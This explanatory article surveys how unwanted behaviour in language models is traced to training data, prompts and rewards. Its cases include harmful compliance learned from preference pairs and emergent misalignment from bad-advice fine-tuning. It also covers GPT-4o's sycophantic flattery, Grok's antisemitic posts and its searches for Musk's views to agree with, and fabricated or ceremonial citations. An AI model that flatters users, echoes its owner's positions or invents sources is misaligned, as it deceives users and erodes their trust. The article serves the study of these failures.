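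Removing pairs worked much better in Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, February 2026). After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. Ai2 had published the checkpoints from before and after preference training, so the researchers knew the change had occurred during that stage and could look for the pairs responsible.

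They collected 150 requests that the earlier model refused and the later one answered. For each request, they fed both responses to the earlier model, averaged its activations over each response, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences is a direction *v* that represents the change in behaviour. They did the same for the two answers of every preference pair and scored the pair by

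cos(*v*, *a*(chosen) − *a*(rejected)),

where *a* is the average activation. A high score means that the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the later model's responses differ from the earlier model's. In the pairs that ranked highest, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Xiao and Aranguri then repeated preference training without the 30,000 highest-ranking pairs, out of about 378,000. On 120 prompts from real conversations, the harmful behaviour fell by 63 percent, with no loss on tests of mathematics, following instructions or needless refusals. When they kept those pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it fell by 78 percent, with a small loss in mathematics. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and leaving out answers from the four most problematic models reduced the behaviour by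 84 percent.

This is strong evidence that the selected pairs, taken together, caused much of the change. The researchers think the effect of swapping suggests that many of the pairs were mislabeled. Their examples support this, but the larger reduction from swapping is weaker evidence, because a swapped pair also teaches the model to refuse. The experiment can't show that any single pair mattered, since the researchers removed thousands at a time.

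Scoring the whole dataset with this method cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having GPT-5-mini judge every pair. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, it reduced the behaviour more than either alternative did, but both alternatives did better at the smallest number of pairs they tried removing.

Bhalla and colleagues found the same problem in newer data. They removed the 5 percent of pairs in which the rejected answer resembled a refusal much more than the chosen one did. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average rate of harmful responses was 9.0 percent before preference training, 14.3 percent after training on all the pairs, and 5.1 percent after training on the remaining pairs. In all four models they tested, filtering brought the rate below its level before preference training. They also subtracted a score for unwanted behaviour from the reward, which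 reduced harmful responses further but made some models refuse more harmless requests.

Ranking preference pairs by influence doesn't explain why one kind of pair prevailed over another, as *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) points out. When the paper traced why Olmo 3 had learned to agree with users who show signs of psychosis, the highest-ranking pair favoured complying and the lowest-ranking pair favoured refusing.

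The same study found that a model became less safe after training on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, even though the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The model learned to imitate the chosen answers, which were less safe than what it would have written by itself. An investigator therefore needs to know how the model answered before this training, as well as how the chosen and rejected answers differ.

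### Habits that survived the removal of suspected examples

Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to trace habits to SFT examples and mostly failed. They fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint from after mid-training on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the SFT data for the model's reasoning version. To reduce computation, they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

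They chose seven habits that became more common after this training:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical theories
- leaning towards liberal positions
- leaning towards positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each habit, they scored every training example with several methods, including EK-FAC, a comparison of activations, a language model as judge, and a probe. The probe was a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognize the habit. They removed the 10 percent of examples with the highest scores, trained again, and compared the result with that of removing a random 10 percent. They repeated this with 25 percent.

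For most habits, the targeted removal worked no better than random removal. The model told users that their feelings were valid just as often after the researchers removed the 10 percent of examples most strongly linked to this habit, even though only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". In one case, targeted removal with a probe seemed to have eliminated the references to ethical theories, but that model had become a poor assistant and showed few of the other habits either.

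Changing the examples worked no better than removing them. When Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, the share of answers with bold type did not fall. Most of the habits still appeared when they trained the model only on coding problems.

Refusal was the clear exception. Removing the suspected examples made the model refuse less, and training only on coding problems did not make it refuse more. When the researchers added the suspected examples to the coding problems, refusals returned. This is good evidence that the model learned to refuse from those examples.

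To check whether their methods could work, Rosser and Lee deliberately gave a model a behaviour whose source they knew. They trained it on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it give misaligned answers on other subjects too. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the researchers selected the examples | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
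|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random selection | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The best methods almost eliminated the planted behaviour, so poor scoring probably doesn't fully explain their failure on the other habits. The planted case was much easier, though, because half of the data taught the behaviour and a reader could recognize those examples by their subject. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced misaligned answers more, so some risky examples may have mattered more than others.

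The negative result has limits, because an adapter trained on 1 percent of the data may learn differently from a full model trained on all of it. Only 49 percent of the adapter-trained model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98 percent for the published Olmo 3 model. The small sample may also have contained too few examples for the model to learn some habits from scratch, so training may have mainly brought out habits it already had.

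### When individual examples matter

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI examined how much individual examples contribute to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each comparison to average out random variation.

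Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the share of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Although all of the examples contained bad advice and a safety classifier had labelled all of them as unsafe, some contributed much more to the misalignment than others.

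Removal had such a modest effect because the model needs very few examples to become misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of the data, or about 295 examples, made it about as misaligned as training on the full set. Depending on which 5 percent the researchers chose, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20 to 60 percent. Removing 1,180 of the 5,900 examples therefore still leaves the model with plenty to learn from.

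The influential examples also differed between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring with Qwen and Llama models, and all of them became misaligned after training on the same advice. But when they filtered Olmo's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. For career and educational advice, some models' rankings were negatively correlated. Two runs of the same model agreed much better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. An outsider therefore can't reliably use an open model to find the examples that are most harmful to a closed one.

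Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. The most influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the model less than choosing them by influence score.

### Why the results disagree

Many kinds of data can contribute to a behaviour that appears in very specific situations. The invented links were narrow in this way, and removing every pair with a link in the chosen answer prevented only a small part of the increase. Other narrow behaviours may come from a few recognizable examples, while broad habits come from the whole dataset. Refusal fits this explanation well, because examples of it are easy to recognize and coding problems don't teach it. The result of a retraining test depends on whether the model can still learn the behaviour from the data that remains.

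The type of training may matter too. A preference pair contains a direct comparison, so pairs that reward compliance over refusal push the model toward compliance. In SFT, every example shows how an assistant writes, and coding solutions alone may be enough to bring out a whole set of assistant habits. The results for formatting support this explanation. Bhalla and colleagues largely returned formatting to its level before preference training, either by ignoring the relevant tokens or by adjusting the reward. Rosser and Lee could not reduce bold type even by deleting it from all the SFT examples. However, the two groups used different models and started from different stages. The type of training also can't be the whole explanation, because removing examples changed refusal in both SFT and preference training.

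Rosser and Lee favour a third explanation, that many of the habits were already present after mid-training. Some of the instructions in Olmo 3's mid-training data come from a collection that Ai2 later reused for SFT. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's responses with "Okay,", most of its habits moved closer to those of the fine-tuned model. SFT may therefore have brought out an existing assistant character, along with its habits.

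They tested this by starting from the checkpoint before mid-training, which needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Removing suspected examples then worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. The improvement supports their explanation, but it was smaller than they expected. In the original experiment, that habit seemed to come from SFT and still survived the removal, so earlier training can't account for every failure.

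Some habits may also spread through examples that don't visibly contain them. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares Gemini and Olmo models and attributes one trait, confusion about dates, largely to transfer from the "teacher" model that generated the SFT data. Removing examples with visible date errors might not stop this transfer. The choice of source models also mattered in Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, where leaving out four of them had the largest effect.

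Influence scores often match the results of real retraining poorly, which probably contributes to some of the failures. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several further studies that found this mismatch. *PRISM* (2026), by contrast, successfully used a refined influence score to guide the repair of a Qwen model that had become dishonest after training on a mixture with 50 percent insecure code. The dishonesty was again planted, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on habits with many sources.

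A combination of these explanations best fits the available results. Removing suspected examples works when they are the main source of a behaviour, but not when other examples or earlier training stages can also produce it. Testing this properly would require tracing the same habits through mid-training, SFT and preference training at full scale, removing the relevant data from one stage at a time and then from all of them.

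### What an investigator would need

Goodfire's experiments depended on fully open models. Leon Bergen, a main author of the Dolci study, explains in Ai2's article *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* that the team could change one part of the training process and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. They therefore did not have to guess which part had caused an effect.

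With the same access, an investigator could study why a model gives a birthday for Kalai instead of answering "I don't know". They could average the direction from "I don't know" to a confident date over many questions about obscure people, rank the preference pairs by how closely they match it, and retrain the model without the highest-ranking pairs. If the model then declined to answer more often, those pairs had trained it to guess. If nothing changed, the guessing could have come from the remaining pairs or from an earlier stage of training.

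None of these studies tried this with false facts, and outsiders could not try it on DeepSeek-V3 without its preference pairs.

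## Investigations of errors in deployed chatbots

Bhalla and colleagues worked with published preference data, but most people use chatbots whose training text, preference pairs and reward signals are secret. When one of these chatbots makes a conspicuous error, outsiders can study only its answers and whatever the company has disclosed about its data. The company holds nearly all the other evidence. In 2025 researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia traced a nonsense term as far as they could with the evidence available to outsiders. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have explained errors in their own chatbots using records that nobody else can see.

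### A nonsense term from misread columns

In November 2022 a Russian chemist commented on PubPeer, a forum where readers criticize published research, about the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in an environmental science paper. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but there is no vegetative kind. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for signs of fraud in papers, found the phrase in several others, most of them with authors from Iran. Magazinov also found a two-column article from 1959 with "vegetative" in the left column directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right. Magazinov suggested that a language model might have picked up the phrase from a bad scan of this article, and that people might then have used the model's text in papers.

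Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) followed up this idea at QUT in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. They identified two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews* whose digital versions run the columns together. If a model learned the phrase from these scans, it copied an error that no human author wrote and that does not appear in the printed journal.

The term "vegetative electron microscopy" may also have come from a mistranslation from Farsi. Two of the Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used it in English captions and abstracts, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Readers of the language blog languagehat, in *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, found more support for this explanation. Some papers follow the term with "SEM", the abbreviation for scanning electron microscope, which would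 be odd if the phrase had been copied from an article about bacterial cells. The two explanations could both be true. One reader imagined an overworked translator who doubted the phrase, searched for it, found the bad scan and kept it.

To test whether language models had learned the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy", the QUT researchers gave several models snippets of the 1950s articles and looked at how the models continued them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the term, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the term, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

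These tests show that the models strongly favour the term in this context, but they are weaker evidence about when it entered the training data. In Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, Witzenberger said that because the term first appears with GPT-3, "we know kind of when this must have happened". But GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more, so GPT-2 might have trained on the phrase without retaining it. BERT is even harder to compare because it fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. A snippet from the original article can also lead a model to recite a passage it has memorized, even if it would never use the term elsewhere. Prompts with new sentences about microscopes would help to show whether a model uses the term outside that passage.

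To find the source, Snoswell and colleagues compared what developers had disclosed about different models' training data. They named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the "most likely vector". Freethink reports that they could do this only because OpenAI had mentioned the archive in its paper on GPT-3. According to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. The archive is therefore a sensible first guess for almost anything GPT-3 learned from text, but that share is little evidence that this particular phrase came from it. Freethink overstates the evidence when it says the team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory.

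| Step | Evidence | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans joined words from two columns | The printed pages and their digital text | Shown | Nothing further |
| Someone confused two Farsi words | The words differ by one dot, and some papers add "SEM" | Inferred | The Farsi drafts |
| GPT-3 and later models favour the term | Completion tests | Shown for snippets of the 1950s articles | For other contexts, tests with new sentences |
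| GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl | OpenAI named the archive, and older models did not produce the term | Inferred | GPT-3's training text, labelled by source |
| The scans taught it, not the Iranian papers | The models completed text from the scanned articles | Inferred | The training text, and retraining without each source |
| Models then put it into new papers | The term became more common in the 2020s | Inferred | The authors' drafts and chat records |

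Anyone can download Common Crawl, but it holds more than 9.5 petabytes, which makes it hard to search. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a filtered selection of it, so finding the bad scans in the archive would show only that GPT-3 could have trained on them. With OpenAI's selection and an index like the one behind OLMoTrace, researchers could find out in seconds whether the model had trained on the scans, the Iranian papers, both or neither. They would still have to retrain the model to determine which source mattered.

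The researchers do not appear to have followed their article with a formal paper or published tests on newer models. QUT's *'Digital Fossils' Behind Bizarre AI Glitch in Scientific Papers* refers readers to the same article. New tests would be harder to interpret than the first ones because news coverage has since put the phrase on many web pages. A model tested today may have learned from articles about the error either to complete the phrase or to label it as nonsense. Snoswell and colleagues note that developers can't filter out every page with the phrase without losing the pages that correct it.

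### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a much easier starting point in April 2025 because it knew what it had just changed. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the effect, then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

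OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, compared this account to a good report on a service outage. He had found OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin".

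An example with invented numbers shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has the weight *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*  flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*.

When the weight on user feedback, *w*, is 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering answer scores 0.63. At *w* = 0.2 the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66, but at *w* = 0.3 the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. If three changes each move a tenth of the weight to user feedback, a developer who tests them one at a time will find no problem, even though training on all three together will reward flattery.

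Restoring the old version of GPT-4o brought back more balanced answers, so something in the update was responsible for the sycophancy, but this doesn't show that it was the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", writes that each change "may have played a part", and reports no training run that left out one change and kept the others. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment in which Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, welcomed the account but called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

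With open preference data, outsiders can at least test how well adjusting the reward controls sycophancy. When Bhalla and colleagues penalized sycophancy in the reward, general sycophancy fell only to about its level after SFT, and strong penalties lowered the model's scores on other tests. They had more success where the preference data contained a clear signal for the trait. Removing a bad reward signal may therefore leave the sycophancy that the model learned earlier.

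OpenAI's account of why its tests missed the problem is more reliable, since it concerns the company's own procedures. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. But these tests partly relied on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so they were badly suited to revealing problems with that training. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company now calls that the wrong decision.

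According to the same account, OpenAI at the time used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases. It has promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block one. Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives depends on how companies choose between versions of a model, and there is little public evidence of that. The GPT-4o update is one documented case in which a favourable measurement outweighed testers' doubts, although the measurement was users' approval, not accuracy on a benchmark.

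### Goblins in ChatGPT

In April 2026 people noticed an instruction in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported. The instruction showed that OpenAI knew of a habit of mentioning these creatures and wanted to suppress it, but did not explain the habit. LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, provided evidence of the habit from its own traffic. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* then described about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to mention goblins in simple one-question chats.

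According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI published its explanation soon after the instruction attracted attention. The investigation had begun months earlier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the two words to be included in a check of the model's verbal habits.

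The cause began to emerge with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest. OpenAI argues that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if they came from a general internet trend.

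A playful prompt might explain why answers in the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins more often, but not why the mentions increased from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex to examine answers its models generated during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared the reward scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

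If the reward had scored answers with and without creatures equally, one would expect a figure close to half. The actual figure makes the reward a likely cause, though OpenAI doesn't say how large the advantage was. The figure also doesn't show which feature of the answers the reward favoured. Answers with goblins may be more playful in other ways, so the reward could have favoured playfulness and increased the goblins as a side effect, much as a preference for detailed answers can teach a model to add links. OpenAI's own summary of the process begins with a reward for playful style. One could test this explanation by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answer and scoring both versions, but OpenAI reports no such test.

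The habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Since the Nerdy reward applied only to answers with the prompt, OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers without it. That is plausible, but some other part of the training run could have raised both rates, and only a run without the Nerdy reward would rule this out.

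*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026) offers some outside support for OpenAI's account. It describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were trained to put "Goblin" into every answer, each with a different fixed text before the user's question. When the researchers tested the models with other texts in that position, how far the habit spread varied widely with the text used in training. It tended to spread less when the training text moved the model's activations further from its default persona. Transfer of the kind OpenAI describes is therefore possible but not inevitable. However, the experiment used fine-tuning on examples, while OpenAI's models learned the habit in reinforcement learning.

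The last step in OpenAI's explanation is the reuse of model answers. Developers often use answers generated in reinforcement learning as examples for SFT. If some of these answers mention goblins, the next model learns to imitate them and mentions goblins more often. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

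When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking used fewer creature words, which confirms that the personality prompt had been causing many of them. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the idea that the habit had spread into its training. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models use fewer of them, that won't show which measure was needed.

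### Would the method work for false facts?

The goblin metaphors were a stylistic habit, and most were not false statements. OpenAI could count them by searching for a word. To trace a false claim this way, the company would need a program that recognizes the falsehood in ordinary conversations. This is easy for some errors, like dead links or a wrong date for the model's knowledge cutoff, but most others can be recognized only if someone already knows the truth.

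Comparing reward scores would also work well for errors that follow a pattern. OpenAI could compare the rewards for a guessed date and for "I don't know" on questions about the birthdays of obscure people. If the guesses consistently scored higher, it would have found a training incentive to guess. But a reward that favours any definite date can't explain why a model chose a particular date.

Rare errors are also harder to trace. ChatGPT mentioned goblins in answers on many subjects, so OpenAI had enough cases to see that the mentions were concentrated under one personality. A false date about one professor may appear only a few times, too few to calculate a meaningful percentage.

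### Grok and its instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok gave faulty answers several times in 2025 because of instructions that the company had placed before users' questions. Such errors are the quickest to create and trace, since changing an instruction requires no training. According to PolitiFact, users found in February that someone had altered the instructions to stop Grok from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

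On 14 May, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about unrelated things, such as a picture of a dog. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI attributed this to an "unauthorised modification" of the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. But *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI did not disclose the exact change or who had made it. Grok produced a detailed version of the instruction when users asked, but a model can invent such a text, so this was poor evidence without the company's records.

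In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, was that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. They remained active for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran "multiple ablations", meaning that it removed parts of the text and checked whether the behaviour changed. According to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), three lines were responsible:

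- one told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct"
- one told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- one told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put engagement above its other values and repeat the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. Of all the companies' methods described here, this comes closest to a retraining test, and it is far cheaper, because the same model can answer with and without a line within seconds. xAI did not say how many prompts it tried or how often the hateful answers returned when it restored each line.

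Outsiders can run the same experiment if they have the system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok avoided judging whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the one from 6 July, which told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, it took a position. Because the reporters changed only the prompt, they could attribute the difference to it with some confidence, provided the model behind the interface stayed the same. Repeating each question many times would also guard against differences caused by random sampling.

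The July failure shows the limits of this approach. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Anyone who reran the published versions to explain the antisemitic posts would have tested the wrong text. Another possible cause was public. Fortune (2025) quoted Lucas Hansen, of the nonprofit CivAI, who linked Grok's apparent move to the right to newly published instructions that told it to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI's three lines don't include these instructions. To find out whether they contributed to the posts, an outsider would have needed both sets of text and the threads Grok was answering.

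Instructions do not fully explain Grok's answers. After the February incident, xAI said it had withdrawn the change, but in tests in April Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control, though a change in the material Grok retrieved might have had a similar effect.

Retrieval certainly contributed to the next incident. Willison (2025) reported xAI's explanation from July that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The meme came from the earlier failure, which therefore contributed to the new one. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said, reasoning that it should agree with the company. xAI changed the prompt to stop this, but wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according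 to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A new instruction can suppress behavior that comes from training, as OpenAI's ban on goblins was meant to do, so its success is not evidence that the old prompt caused the problem.

### How far to trust a company's own report

No outsider could have calculated what share of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from one personality, or compared the reward scores of answers that users never saw. Developers can also search the real training data, which the QUT researchers could not do. Developers' reports are therefore often the only evidence about the cause of an error in a commercial chatbot.

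The companies also decide which evidence to publish, and parts of the same report can deserve different levels of trust. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, so the admission is fairly credible. In its statements about an unauthorized change, xAI blamed one person and spared the company's leadership. The statements may be true, but xAI published no change log or other record that would let anyone check them. Technical explanations fall somewhere in between, because admitting to a faulty reward signal embarrasses a company but also lets it announce that it has solved the problem.

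Outsiders can check some consequences of an explanation even if they can't repeat the investigation. Users could see whether the flattery stopped when OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o. If OpenAI has found the source of the goblins, models whose training began after the fix should mention goblins less, even without an instruction to avoid them. Such results can show that an explanation is false, but they are less useful for choosing between explanations that predict the same thing, such as a faulty reward and contaminated SFT data.

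OpenAI could make its account of the goblins much easier to assess without releasing a model or its full training data. It could publish how much the reward favored goblins in each dataset, some of the paired answers with their scores, and the results of a small training run without the Nerdy reward. An independent auditor with access to the reward model could run the word-replacement test in an afternoon. For Grok, Willison proposed that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when it goes into use, which would have prevented the gap between the deployed and published prompts that mattered in July.

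Even excellent reports would be a poor sample of the errors chatbots make. OpenAI and xAI explained these failures after users noticed them and the press took an interest, or after the company had to withdraw something. The causes they found were recent changes to rewards and prompts, which are the easiest to find because the company can compare the model before and after the change. It cannot make that comparison for an error present since pretraining, and no company is likely to investigate why its chatbot gets one computer scientist's birthday wrong.

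## What users can check: citations and the model's own explanations

Someone who gets a wrong birthday for Kalai from a commercial chatbot has none of the records that OpenAI and xAI used in their investigations. They can reword the question to see how stable the error is, open any links in the answer, and ask the chatbot where it got the date. The model may have got the date from somewhere other than the source given in its links or explanation, so these can be less useful than they seem.

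### How an answer gets its links

When a chatbot searches the web, a program inserts text from some of the results into the prompt, with a label for each page. The model includes these labels in its answer, and the program turns them into links. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how presentation affects which documents get cited, uses an instruction modelled on commercial products. Under this instruction, the model must answer only from the supplied pages, label every factual sentence with its sources, and say what is missing if the pages are insufficient.

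The model generates the labels the same way as the words before them, and nothing records which page affected which sentence. It can also produce a date for Kalai from what it learned in training and add the label of Kalai's homepage, because a homepage is a likely place for such a fact. Other systems write the answer first and then look for matching pages. As Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, links added this way cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

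A page that affected a sentence may not be linked. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited 13.3 percent of the pages its searches returned, and Claude 19.9 percent. About 5 percent of the links in ChatGPT's answers matched none of the recorded search results.

Research agents, which write long reports from many searches, add another step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which one model makes a plan, others write short research notes with citations, and another writes the report from this material. A mistake can enter in the notes, and the report may then repeat it while linking to a page that has the fact right.

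### Three tests of a citation

Suppose the chatbot answers "15 June" and links to a web page. The link can pass or fail three separate tests.

| Test | How to check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists | Open the link | Whether it says anything about Kalai's birthday |
| The page supports the sentence | Read the page | Whether the page is right, and whether the model relied on it |
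| The model used the page | Change the date on the page and generate the answer again | Whether the page is right |

Users can carry out the first two tests themselves. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for research agents usually test whether a cited page supports the claim, but not whether the cited address exists. In one such benchmark it quotes, the page supported the claim for 78 percent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent from Claude with search. At the higher rate, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that don't support the text.

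### News answers in the EBU and BBC study

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest international studies of AI news answers. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

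| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with significant sourcing issues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing issues included missing links, links to pages that did not support the claim, and unverifiable claims about sources. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as attributing a statement to a broadcaster while linking to another organization or to nothing. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 percent of answers. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini made them in response to the request for particular sources, so it might do better on questions that don't include such a request.

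Between 18 and 22 percent of each assistant's answers had significant accuracy issues, so Gemini's answers were about as accurate as the others but much harder to check because of their poor sourcing.

Some links in the study help explain an error. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and linked to a BBC article from 2006. The article was probably correct when it was published, and anyone who opened it could see where the outdated claim came from.

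Other links lead to pages that don't contain the claim or don't exist. In May 2025 ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was pope, although he had died in April. One of its two links went to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which does not contain the claim. The model may have learned the claim from training text written before April or taken it from an old page on Yle's site, and readers can't tell which from the links. Yle's journalists describe such links as "ceremonial citations". Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced plausible addresses for pages that had never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted the articles.

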